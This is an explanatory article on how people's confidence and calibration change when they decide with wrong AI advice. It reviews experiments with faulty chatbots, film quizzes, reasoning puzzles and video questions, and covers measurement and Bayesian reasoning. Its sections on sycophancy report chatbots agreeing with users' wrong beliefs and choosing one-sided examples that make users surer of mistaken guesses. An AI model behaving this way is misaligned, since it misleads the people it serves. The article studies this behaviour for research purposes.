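# Confidence after wrong decisions made with AI advice

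## How confidence and accuracy are measured when people decide with AI

People who follow wrong advice from an AI system often make worse decisions than they would have made alone, and in some experiments they are also more confident in those decisions. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study this combination partly because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it.

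Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, quizzed people on small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that their language model almost always got wrong. Some participants could consult the model and submit its answer as their own. Participants rated how sure they were from 0 to 100. Among those with no money at stake, participants who could consult the AI gave an average rating of 75.9 and got about 10% of the questions right, while those without AI gave an average rating of 29.6 and got about 28% right.

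The 46 points are the difference between two groups of people. They don't show that the AI made this woman 46 points surer, because nobody asked how sure she was before she saw the advice. Much of the disagreement over AI and overconfidence comes from readers making similar mistakes about what an experiment measured.

### Confidence, calibration and sensitivity

Confidence here means how certain a person says they are that their own answer is correct, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. It differs from trust, which is the person's opinion of the AI. Someone can distrust chatbots in general and still feel sure of an answer that one supplied.

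Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many decisions. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), defines people as well calibrated if, of all the statements to which they assign a given probability, the proportion that are true equals that probability. If someone gives many answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be right. If only 70% are right, the person is overconfident, and if 95% are right, the person is underconfident.

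Calibration is measured over many decisions, so someone who gives an answer 70% confidence and turns out to be wrong has made no calibration error, because three in ten such answers should be wrong. Later researchers have not always kept to this. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) assessed each answer separately, since people decide case by case whether to accept an AI's suggestion. They sorted answers by high or low confidence and by right or wrong, and labelled every confident wrong answer "over-confident". The label is useful for counting, but it also applies to well-calibrated people, who should expect one in ten of the answers they give at 90% confidence to be wrong.

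The calibration gap is mean confidence minus percentage correct, so a positive gap is overconfidence. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) scores people the same way. It counts anyone between −5 and +5 as well calibrated and anyone above +15 as very overconfident. About one in five of its respondents were well calibrated. The gap can grow because confidence rises or because accuracy falls. Suppose a person's confidence stays at 60 while faulty advice lowers their accuracy from 60% to 30%. Their gap grows from 0 to +30, although their confidence hasn't changed. A wider gap with AI therefore doesn't prove that the AI raised anyone's confidence, and a reader needs both the confidence and accuracy figures to tell whether it did.

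Metacognition is a person's monitoring of their own knowledge and judgement. Part of it is metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of their average confidence. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish this from metacognitive bias, the general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings, and complain that researchers often conflate the two.

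Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, each make ten decisions with AI help and get six right and four wrong. Anna rates her confidence at 80 for every answer. Ben rates his at 90 for his right answers and 65 for his wrong ones.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six right answers | 80 | 90 |
| Confidence on the four wrong answers | 80 | 65 |
| Mean confidence | 80 | 80 |
| Percentage correct | 60 | 60 |
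| Calibration gap | +20 | +20 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0 | 25 |
| Expected calibration error | 20 | 32 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.175 |

Both are overconfident by 20 points. But Ben could catch all four of his mistakes by rechecking every answer he rated below 80, while Anna can't use her ratings to tell which answers to recheck. The row for the simple difference in confidence between right and wrong answers captures this, and *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* lists that measure as discrimination. Researchers who want a measure less open to bias use signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise, and especially a measure called meta-d′.

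The last two rows use standard formulas, and they rank Anna and Ben differently. Expected calibration error, which Ma and colleagues use, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. Anna has a single group, with a gap of 20 points. Ben's six answers at 90 were all right, a gap of 10 points, and his four answers at 65 were all wrong, a gap of 65. His weighted average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 65, or 32 points. The Brier score is the mean of (f − c)², where f is the stated probability as a fraction and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ben does better on this measure because it also takes into account how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Ten decisions are far too few for either figure to be stable, but the two measures can still rank people differently with more data, because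 being better calibrated is different from being better at knowing when one is wrong.

### What psychologists knew before AI advice

People are often overconfident even without AI. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave typical figures from research in the 1970s: people were right about 60% of the time when they said they were 70% sure, and about 75% of the time when they said 90%. When they said they were absolutely certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, yet they were willing to bet money on those answers. Weather forecasters, who had years of daily practice at stating probabilities, did much better. Overconfidence was greatest on the hardest questions, while people were underconfident on quite easy ones. To measure how AI affects overconfidence, an experiment therefore needs a comparison group that answers the same questions without AI.

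Lichtenstein and colleagues also warned that perfect calibration is impossible when many people answer only a handful of questions and most of those are ones people tend to get wrong, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. This matters for experiments with faulty AI. The film quiz had six questions, and Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The absolute size of a calibration gap in such experiments depends heavily on which questions the experimenters chose, so it would be rash to assume the same gap in everyday use. Differences between groups that answered the same questions are more reliable.

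A separate line of research looked at how people use a machine's output, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, even when it contradicts their own judgement. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* that some of the earliest worries concerned aviation, where automated flight decks turned pilots from active controllers into monitors who had to step in when the system could not cope. They also describe fingerprint examiners who work from a computer's ranked list of candidates, and who declare too many false matches near the top and miss true ones further down.

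Automation bias is a behaviour, and experimenters measure it by counting how often people follow or override the AI. A person follows the AI by giving its answer as their own, and overrides it by giving a different answer after seeing it. Neither count measures how sure the person felt. Someone who has no idea of the answer may enter the AI's with a confidence of 20, which is sensible and leaves them open to correction. Someone else may enter the same answer with a confidence of 90. Both have followed the AI equally, but only the second person has a problem with confidence.

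### Three claims and the designs that test them

The statement that AI makes people overconfident can mean at least three things:

- (a) People with access to AI are surer on average than people without it.
- (b) People are as sure when the AI's advice is wrong as when it is right.
- (c) The same person's confidence in an answer rises from before the advice to after it.

Any one of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of experiment.

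To test whether access to AI raises average confidence, experimenters have to assign access at random, because people who choose to use AI may differ from the rest in ability, trust or interest in the task. Marcoccia and colleagues did this, as did Shaw and Nave in their first experiment. In both experiments, people with access could ignore the AI, and Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chat on only a little over half of the questions. Comparing only those who opened it with the group that had no AI would undo the random assignment, because people may well consult the AI on the questions that confuse them. The safe comparison includes everyone who had access, whether or not they consulted the AI, but it probably understates the advice's effect on those who read it.

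To test whether people are as confident when AI advice is wrong as when it is right, researchers compare confidence between the two kinds of trial. In a faulty trial, the advice is wrong by design, and the experimenter has to choose at random which trials are faulty. Pearson and colleagues did this in a study where participants judged whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or a synthetic image. The AI's recommendation was right for 40 faces and wrong for the other 40, and a face labelled correctly for some participants was labelled incorrectly for others. Without that swap, the faulty trials might have contained the harder faces, which could also have explained any difference in confidence.

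Pearson and colleagues took their baseline accuracy from an earlier study instead of recruiting a group to judge the faces unaided, so their experiment provides little evidence on whether advice raises confidence overall. In the film quiz, the AI was almost never right, which leaves too few accurate trials for comparison. Shaw and Nave randomised both access to the AI and its accuracy in their first experiment. The second claim is that two averages are the same, and failing to find a significant difference supports it only if the experiment was large enough to detect one.

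The third claim most resembles the everyday phrase "it made me more certain", and neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues tested it. Testing it requires a judgement-first design, in which people answer alone, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Ma and colleagues used this sequence in an income-prediction task, where participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided. The design can test the third claim only if the experimenter asks for confidence again at the end.

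Confidence ratings taken from one person before and after AI advice can be hard to interpret because they do not always concern the same answer. Suppose a man says the football shirts in a film were red and rates his confidence at 40. He then sees the AI answer "green", switches, and rates his confidence in green at 75. His confidence in his current answer has risen by 35 points, but his confidence in red has fallen sharply. An average that mixes people who switched with people who stayed is therefore hard to interpret. Answering again might also raise confidence without any advice, so the experiment needs some people who answer twice and see nothing in between. Committing to an answer first may also change how a person weighs the advice. This matters when applying the results to search engines, where the AI's summary often appears before the reader has formed a view.

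### One rating or many, and on what scale

In their first two experiments, Shaw and Nave asked people at the end of the test for a single overall rating of how well they thought they had done. In the third, they asked for a rating after every question. An overall rating is enough to compare people with and without AI and to estimate a rough calibration gap, but it cannot show whether confidence dropped on the faulty trials. At best, the experimenter can check whether people who happened to get more faulty trials gave lower ratings at the end. An overall rating also cannot measure sensitivity, because two people can give the same rating even if one is better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau make the general point that a single rating of performance cannot distinguish a reluctance to admit doing badly from a real blindness to one's errors.

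Researchers can measure confidence by asking people to rate it after each question, but asking may change how people answer. When Marcoccia and colleagues added a confidence question to a film quiz, participants without AI declined to answer 17% of the time, compared with 36% and 44% in the two earlier versions. They suspected that asking for a rating had led people to guess, and they dropped it from the next experiment.

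Pearson and colleagues measured confidence on a five-point scale, from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", which also limits what their results can show. The scale can show sensitivity, meaning whether people choose higher points when they are right than when they are wrong. Having so few points seems to make little difference. *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence*, a study of recognition memory, compared scales of 5, 20 and 100 points and found that ratings tracked accuracy about equally well on each. Five points are also enough to compare groups, or faulty trials with accurate ones.

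Measuring calibration, by contrast, requires a confidence rating that can be compared with a percentage correct. Fleming and Lau observe that a rating of "4" means little outside its experiment, whereas a probability of 0.7 implies that seven in ten such answers should be right. Pearson and colleagues nonetheless drew a diagonal line for "perfect calibration" across their plot of accuracy against the five points of the confidence scale. Drawing that line requires assigning a percentage to each point, which participants had not done. With two possible answers, a pure guess is right half the time, so "not at all confident" could reasonably mean 50%, but it could mean something nearer zero to a participant who did not think of it that way.

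A scale from 0 to 100 reduces the problem but does not remove it. Marcoccia and colleagues asked "How confident are you about your answer?", and a participant who moves the slider to 76 may be reporting a strong feeling without meaning that 76 such answers in 100 would be right. If people use the slider in the same loose way with and without AI, the comparison between the groups still holds. But a calibration gap computed from those ratings may be wrong, because it treats each rating as a probability of being right.

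## Experiments in which wrong AI answers raised confidence

Some of the earliest evidence that people can do worse with an AI system while thinking they did better comes from programming. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five short tasks where it is easy to leave a security hole, such as writing code that encrypts a message or adds a name to a database. They gave 33 of them, chosen at random, an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The other 14 worked without it, and everyone could search the web. On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote insecure code more often. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

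Insecure code often runs just as well as secure code, so the programmers may have seen no error that would make them doubt their work. Participants in most of the later experiments were in a similar position, because nobody told them which of their answers were wrong. The programming result is weak, though, because the comparison group had only fourteen people and two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. At most it supports claim (a), that people with access to AI are more confident on average than people without it.

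### Puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave tested many more people, on questions with a single right answer. They used seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 participants. Of these, 121 were assigned to solve the puzzles alone, and the other 238 had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. They could ask the chatbot anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. The puzzles that got wrong answers were chosen at random for each participant.

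When participants opened the chat on a faulty trial, they followed the wrong answer 79.8% of the time. On accurate trials they followed the advice 92.7% of the time, so they caught some of the errors. People without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while people with access got 71.0% right on accurate trials and 31.5% on faulty ones. Overall confidence, which everyone rated at the end, averaged 77.0 with AI and 65.3 without. Because access to AI was random, this is good evidence for claim (a).

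This result is weaker evidence that AI made people badly calibrated. If accurate and faulty trials were equally common, people with AI got about 51% right overall, compared with 45.8% for people without it, so their extra confidence came with some extra accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy works out to about 20 points without AI and about 26 with it. It therefore widened by only about 6 points, although confidence rose by nearly 12.

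How far the gap widens depends on how often the experimenters make the chatbot give wrong answers. The gap at other error rates can be calculated by assuming that confidence stays at 77 regardless of the chatbot's accuracy. If the chatbot had been right on two-thirds of the puzzles, people with AI would have scored about 58%, and their gap would have matched that of people without AI. If it had always been right, their gap would have shrunk to 6 points, and if it had always been wrong, the gap would have grown to about 45. The first experiment therefore shows that confidence rose more than was justified when the chatbot was wrong half the time, but it can't show that access to AI makes calibration worse in general.

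These calculations assume that people don't lose confidence when the advice is bad. The first experiment allows a rough check, because some participants happened to get more faulty trials than others. Each additional faulty trial lowered confidence at the end by an estimated 1.1 points, but the plausible range ran from a drop of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.6, so the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy fell, by calculation, between 5 and 6 points per additional faulty trial. Even the largest plausible drop in confidence was only about half the drop in accuracy.

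Shaw and Nave's second experiment, which studied time pressure, adds little on this point. All 485 participants had access to the chatbot, so their confidence could not be compared with that of a group without AI, and they rated it only once, at the end.

Their third experiment is a much better test of claim (b), that people are as sure when the advice is wrong as when it is right. The 450 participants, recruited online, rated their confidence after every puzzle. Each had the chatbot for all the puzzles except one, which came at a random point in the test. Average confidence was 82.2 with the chatbot and 77.5 without it. These averages appear to combine participants paid a flat fee with others who also got bonuses and feedback.

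Shaw and Nave found no detectable difference in confidence between accurate and faulty trials (p = .682). The estimate was fairly precise, with a plausible range of about two points either way (calculated here from the standard error, assuming they standardised the ratings). But across the three experiments, participants opened the chat on only a little over half of the trials, and on the rest they never saw the advice. On the trials where they did open it, a difference of four or five points could have gone undetected.

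That would still be tiny compared with the difference in accuracy. Participants got 74.4% of the puzzles right on accurate trials and 37.7% on faulty ones. Their confidence was about 82 on both, which works out to overconfidence of about 8 points when the advice was right and about 45 when it was wrong. The third experiment supports claim (b) well, but it can't test claim (c) because each person's ratings with and without the chatbot were for different puzzles.

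Shaw and Nave go a little further in their abstract, writing that using the AI raised confidence "even following errors". They compare having the chatbot with not having it, and don't report average confidence separately for people who opened the chat or for people who copied a wrong answer. The people who copied wrong answers probably felt surer as a result, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm it.

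### Cognitive surrender

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. In what they call cognitive surrender, a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and no deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. They treat automation bias as a narrower idea that covers particular errors people make with automated aids, while surrender is a general readiness to let an outside system do one's reasoning. They think surrender can be rational, since deferring to a better judge is sometimes the best policy.

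Nobody can observe scrutiny directly, so Shaw and Nave inferred it from participants' answers. From the three experiments, they pooled the trials in which the participant opened the chat and the AI was wrong. They counted a trial as surrender if the participant followed the AI (73.2% of these trials) and as offloading if the participant overrode it and got the puzzle right (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, the participant overrode the AI and was still wrong.

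This way of counting doesn't show why someone followed the AI. Participants would count as having surrendered even if they had carefully worked through the explanation and found it convincing, or had thought of the same wrong answer before opening the chat. The second case must have been common, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the intuitive one, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

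A rough calculation from the first experiment's figures suggests that about two-thirds of the people who followed a wrong AI answer would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, and participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the faulty trials. If the advice affected only the trials on which they opened the chat, it caused about 27 wrong answers per 100 of those trials. Participants followed the AI on about 80 of every 100, so about 53 of those 80 answers would have been wrong without it.

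The chatbot did not make those people less accurate, because they would have made the same mistake alone. At most, it made them surer of their answer. If "surrender" means giving up a judgement one would otherwise have made, it is a poor description of many of these cases. It fits the remaining third better, because those people either abandoned a right answer or never worked one out.

In the first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following faulty advice, while those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. The link with trust is hard to interpret because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so having just relied on the chatbot may have led them to rate AI as more trustworthy.

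Shaw and Nave expect people who surrender to show inflated confidence even when they are wrong, and cite an experiment on AI search. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Some participants looked up the figures with an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences without links to sources. The last of the five comparisons involved a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

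On the first four comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and people with the AI tool took about half as long. On the Toyota question, 93% of the people with ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 got wrong information about the Toyota, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them queried the figures after the wrong response. The other 24 got accurate information and chose correctly. Among those who sent a single query, most who got a wrong response had pasted in the question unchanged, while those who got a right one had tended to put it in their own words. The people who got right responses seem to have been lucky in their phrasing rather than more alert to errors.

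Spatharioti and colleagues measured participants' trust in the tool, not their confidence in their choice of car. At the end, participants rated the reliability of the search results from 1 to 5, and the ratings were high and almost identical in the two groups. The ratings covered all five comparisons, and the AI tool had usually been right on the first four, so a high rating was not obviously mistaken. The experiment is strong evidence that people act on wrong AI answers without noticing the error, but it isn't evidence that wrong answers raise confidence.

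In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues gave everyone an AI tool and set it to make errors on the last of three comparisons. Only 26% of the people who saw plain text chose correctly. Other participants saw figures highlighted in red when the model had assigned them a low probability, and between 53% and 58% of these participants chose correctly, mostly because they sent another query to check. Although the highlighting made people more careful with that answer, it made no clear difference to how reliable they thought the tool was.

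### Film questions with an AI that was nearly always wrong

In the puzzle experiments, many people were already drawn to the wrong answer before they saw it on screen. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro instead chose questions that most people would have no answer to, such as what vehicle a character called Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Such details rarely appear in text on the internet, and the language model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, tended to invent them. It named three different cars for Monica, all wrong.

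Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people, all using the same six questions. Participants could always decline to answer, which the researchers call judgement suspension. They counted blank answers, random typing and "I don't know" as suspension, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. In the first experiment (1a), the model replied live, but about one request in ten failed. In the later experiments, participants saw one of three stored model answers to each question, chosen at random.

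In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to consult the AI. In the fifth (4), the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. The table gives the results for participants who had no money at stake.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
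| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

The results hardly varied. With AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", and they answered more questions but got fewer right. The questions help explain the lower accuracy. One asked for the pet of an Egyptian woman in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. Someone guessing might well say a cat, which is correct, but the stored AI answers were a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

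Under the researchers' scoring rules, two of the 18 stored AI answers were acceptable: a green turtle and a white football kit. A person who copied the AI every time would therefore have scored about 11% on average (2 ÷ 18). People with AI in the second film experiment (2) consulted it on an average of 5.4 of the six questions and scored 10%, nearly the same.

The fall in judgement suspension doesn't by itself show that people believed the AI. With no money at stake, someone who thought its answer was probably wrong had nothing to lose by entering it in case it was right. The evidence that they believed it comes from the confidence ratings, which the researchers collected only in experiment 2. Some of its 812 participants could win or lose money. Among those who couldn't, confidence averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If people had been copying answers they doubted, their confidence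 would have stayed low.

The calibration gap rose from 2 points without AI to 66 with it (own calculation). About 46 of the 64 additional points came from higher confidence and about 18 from lower accuracy. A 2-point gap is very small for hard questions, on which people are usually most overconfident, and is partly due to generous scoring. The researchers accepted green, brown or blue for the turtle and "a car" for Monica's vehicle. Stricter rules would have lowered the percentage correct and widened the gap. However, the same rules applied to both groups, and scoring does not affect the 46-point difference in confidence.

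### Testing the film result

The difference may be so large because the researchers asked for a rating after every question, including those that participants had declined to answer. People without AI declined 17% of the time. If they gave a rating of zero whenever they declined, those zeros would have lowered their average, and the comparison would partly be between people who answered and people who didn't.

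The published averages are enough to check how much difference this could make. If every declined answer in the group without AI got a zero, the remaining 83% of answers must have had an average confidence of about 36 to produce the overall average of 29.6 (29.6 ÷ 0.83). In the group with AI, where people declined only 1% of the time, the same correction raises the average from 76 to 77. The difference between the groups would then shrink from 46 points to about 41.

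It could also be larger than the published figure. Some people may have written "I don't know" and then reported that they were entirely sure they didn't know. If every declined answer got a rating of 100, the average for the answers people actually gave would work out to only about 15. The true figure is probably between the two extremes, and in either case people with AI were far more confident.

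Restricting the comparison to questions that people answered also changes accuracy. People without AI got about 33% of their attempted answers right, and people with AI about 10%. If all the declined answers had zeros, the calibration gaps would be about 2 and 67 points, almost the same as before (arithmetic). So the result doesn't depend on how one treats the declined answers.

The finding has other limits. Marcoccia and colleagues had preregistered a prediction about judgement suspension (recorded it publicly before collecting the data), but their analysis of confidence was exploratory. They measured confidence in only one of the five experiments, so nobody has yet repeated the finding with the same questions. A 46-point difference among several hundred people is very unlikely to be chance, but its exact size could differ if the experiment were repeated. The participants were paid 30 pence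 for a short online quiz about films, which gave them little reason to think hard about their answers. When the researchers paid for right answers and deducted money for wrong ones, the difference in confidence narrowed by about 10 points.

The researchers chose both the questions and the model to produce errors. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on Monica's car but were often right on the others. Someone who asked a current chatbot about these films would therefore get better advice than the participants did, and might end up both confident and right. The experiment shows how wrong answers affect confidence, but not how often people get wrong answers in ordinary use. This is less of a problem for the puzzle experiments, because hidden instructions determined whether GPT-4o was right, so its own ability at puzzles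 hardly mattered.

Within those limits, the film quiz is strong evidence for claim (a), the only one of the three claims that its design can test. The puzzle experiments and the film quiz are both reported in preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for journal review.

### How sure people were without the AI

The rise in confidence was almost ten times as large in the film quiz as in the third puzzle experiment. The AI's different error rates are unlikely to explain this, because participants mostly didn't know them. The table shows another possible reason. Its percentages correct for puzzles with AI are averages of the accurate and faulty trials, and all the gaps are calculated by subtraction.

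| Experiment and condition | Mean confidence | Percentage correct | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First puzzle experiment, no AI | 65.3 | 45.8 | +20 |
| First puzzle experiment, with AI | 77.0 | 51.3 | +26 |
| Third puzzle experiment, no AI | 77.5 | 52.7 | +25 |
| Third puzzle experiment, with AI | 82.2 | 56.1 | +26 |
| Film quiz, no AI | 29.6 | 27.6 | +2 |
| Film quiz, with AI | 75.9 | 10.0 | +66 |

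People's confidence with AI was similar in all three experiments, between 76 and 82, while their confidence without it ranged from 30 to 78. The less sure people were on their own, the more their confidence rose with AI. In the third puzzle experiment, where people were already very confident without AI, the calibration gap barely changed.

Three comparisons are too few to establish a rule, and the experiments differed in other ways. For example, people in the film quiz consulted the AI on about nine questions in ten, compared with about half in the puzzle experiments, and this alone would have produced a larger rise. But if the pattern holds, wrong advice would raise confidence most on subjects people know nothing about, where they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

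*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with online videos that fits the pattern. In it, 917 people answered questions about short news and history clips, such as one on the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Everyone could watch the clips, and some participants could also ask a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same clips. For one group, the chatbot was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third. Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

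Many people skipped the part of the clip that contained the answer. Among those who skipped it in the longer clips, people without a chatbot got about half of the questions right, while people with the deceptive chatbot got only about 20% right. The deceptive chatbot lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points among people who watched the relevant part, presumably because they could see that it was wrong. Participants chose whether to watch that part, so the difference between the two groups may partly reflect how careful they were.

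Confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no chatbot, a helpful one or a deceptive one. It was slightly lower among people who hadn't watched the relevant part, but having a chatbot made almost no difference. So even without a chatbot, people who had skipped the relevant part of a longer clip were very sure of their answers, although half of those answers were wrong. Wrong AI answers increased overconfidence here only by lowering accuracy.

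Møller and colleagues found no support for claim (a), but their experiment was a weak test of it because confidence averaged 4.5 out of a maximum of 5 and so had very little room to rise. Confidence did not fall when the answers became wrong, although it had plenty of room to, and this is what claim (b) predicts.

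## How much confidence is reasonable after taking advice

In the puzzle and video experiments, people were about as sure of their answers when the AI was wrong as when it was right. This may be reasonable, because if an AI is usually right, people should be fairly sure of the answers it gives them, including the few that turn out to be wrong. Judging whether they were too confident requires knowing how sure a sensible person would have been with the same information. For simple questions, this can be calculated using probability theory.

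### When the person and the AI make independent errors

Suppose a woman is judging whether faces in photographs are real or synthetic. On her own she is right 70% of the time, and the AI she consults is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the faces she gets wrong. If she judges each face before seeing the AI's answer, 1,000 faces would divide up like this:

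| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She is right | 560 | 140 |
| She is wrong | 240 | 60 |

They agree on 620 faces, and she is right on 560 of those, or 90%. They disagree on 380 faces, and the AI is right on 240 of those, or 63%. So she should be 90% sure after agreement, and 63% sure after switching to the AI's answer. If p is her chance of being right and r is the AI's, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence) gives the general result:

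- Confidence after agreement = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))
- Confidence after switching to the AI's answer = r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + p(1 − r))

Agreement should raise her confidence above the 70% she had before the advice, and disagreement should lower it, even when the AI is wrong. She and the AI are both wrong on 60 of the faces, and she should still be 90% sure on those, because she can't tell them from the 560 on which both are right.

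When she and the AI disagree, she should switch to its answer. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an economic model of workers who receive AI recommendations, gives the general rule that people who want to be right as often as possible should switch whenever their own chance of being right is no higher than the AI's. If she follows this rule, she gets 80% of the faces right with an average confidence of 80, so she is perfectly calibrated and 10 points more confident than she was without the AI. We should therefore expect claim (a), that people with AI are surer on average, to hold for a sensible person with a good adviser. It points to an error only if confidence rises by more than accuracy.

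Disagreeing with an AI can sometimes justify more confidence in the final answer. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone, and starts out 70% sure, should be about 95% sure after switching to the answer of an AI that is right 98% of the time. Switching should raise her confidence whenever the AI's accuracy is above about 84%.

The value of r also has to fit the question. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) considers an AI that reports its confidence with each answer. The best policy is to follow the AI when its confidence is high enough that it is more accurate than the person, and to ignore it otherwise. Similarly, someone who knows that a chatbot is good at history but bad at visual details in films needs a separate r for each subject.

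### When they make the same errors

The figure of 90% after agreement assumes that the woman and the AI make errors independently. Suppose that half the time the AI repeats her answer, perhaps because she typed her opinion into the question, and otherwise judges independently with 80% accuracy. On the 500 faces where it repeats her, they always agree, and she is right on 350. On the other 500, they agree on 310, and she is right on 280 of those. She is therefore right in 630 of 810 agreements, or 78%. If she doesn't know about the repetition, she will be 90% sure, which is 12 points too confident, although her reasoning is sound.

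Agreement among several AI systems raises the same problem. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that people become more confident when a panel of AI advisers is unanimous. If three independent AIs are each 80% accurate and all agree with the woman, she should be more than 99% sure. If the AIs instead always make the same mistakes, they count as one adviser, and she should be 90% sure.

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a test of seven model families in which simply stating an opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X", led the models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. At that rate, even if the models always agreed with right opinions, their agreement should raise the woman's confidence only from 70% to 79% (own calculation).

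Batista and Griffiths also model a longer conversation, in which a perfect Bayesian reasoner sees some data, guesses the rule behind them and tells the chatbot the guess. An unbiased chatbot would reply with fresh examples from the real process, and over many rounds the user would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot replies with examples that fit the user's guess. The user mistakes these for independent evidence and grows surer of the guess with each round. On average, the share of users holding each hypothesis doesn't change. If one user in ten starts with the right rule, about one in ten will have it at the end, but nearly all users will be surer of their guesses.

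In the experiment, 557 people tried a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and participants guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people who see 2-4-6 tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. The table covers four of the experiment's five conditions.

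| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose, with no instructions on sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Sequences chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The sequences generally fitted the true rule, so participants were misled by a one-sided choice of examples rather than by false statements. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so some of the 5-point rise could reflect people's growing attachment to their own guess. About 16% of the people who saw random numbers left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences. This makes the exact size of the difference between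 the two groups uncertain, but the difference is far too large for the dropouts alone to explain.

### How a well-calibrated person can be sure of a wrong answer

Someone who follows a good adviser will be very confident in some wrong answers. With a better adviser, these answers are rarer, but the person should be more confident in each of them. The table shows this for the woman judging faces, again assuming that the errors are independent and that she always follows the AI.

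| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after agreement | 90 | 99 |
| Confidence after switching | 63 | 95 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Average confidence in wrong decisions | 71 | 97 |
| Average confidence in right decisions | 82 | 98 |
| Calibration gap over all decisions | 0 | 0 |

With the better AI, she makes a tenth as many wrong decisions, but she is almost certain that each of them is right. An observer who saw only her wrong decisions would think the better AI had made her badly overconfident, although she is perfectly calibrated with both AIs.

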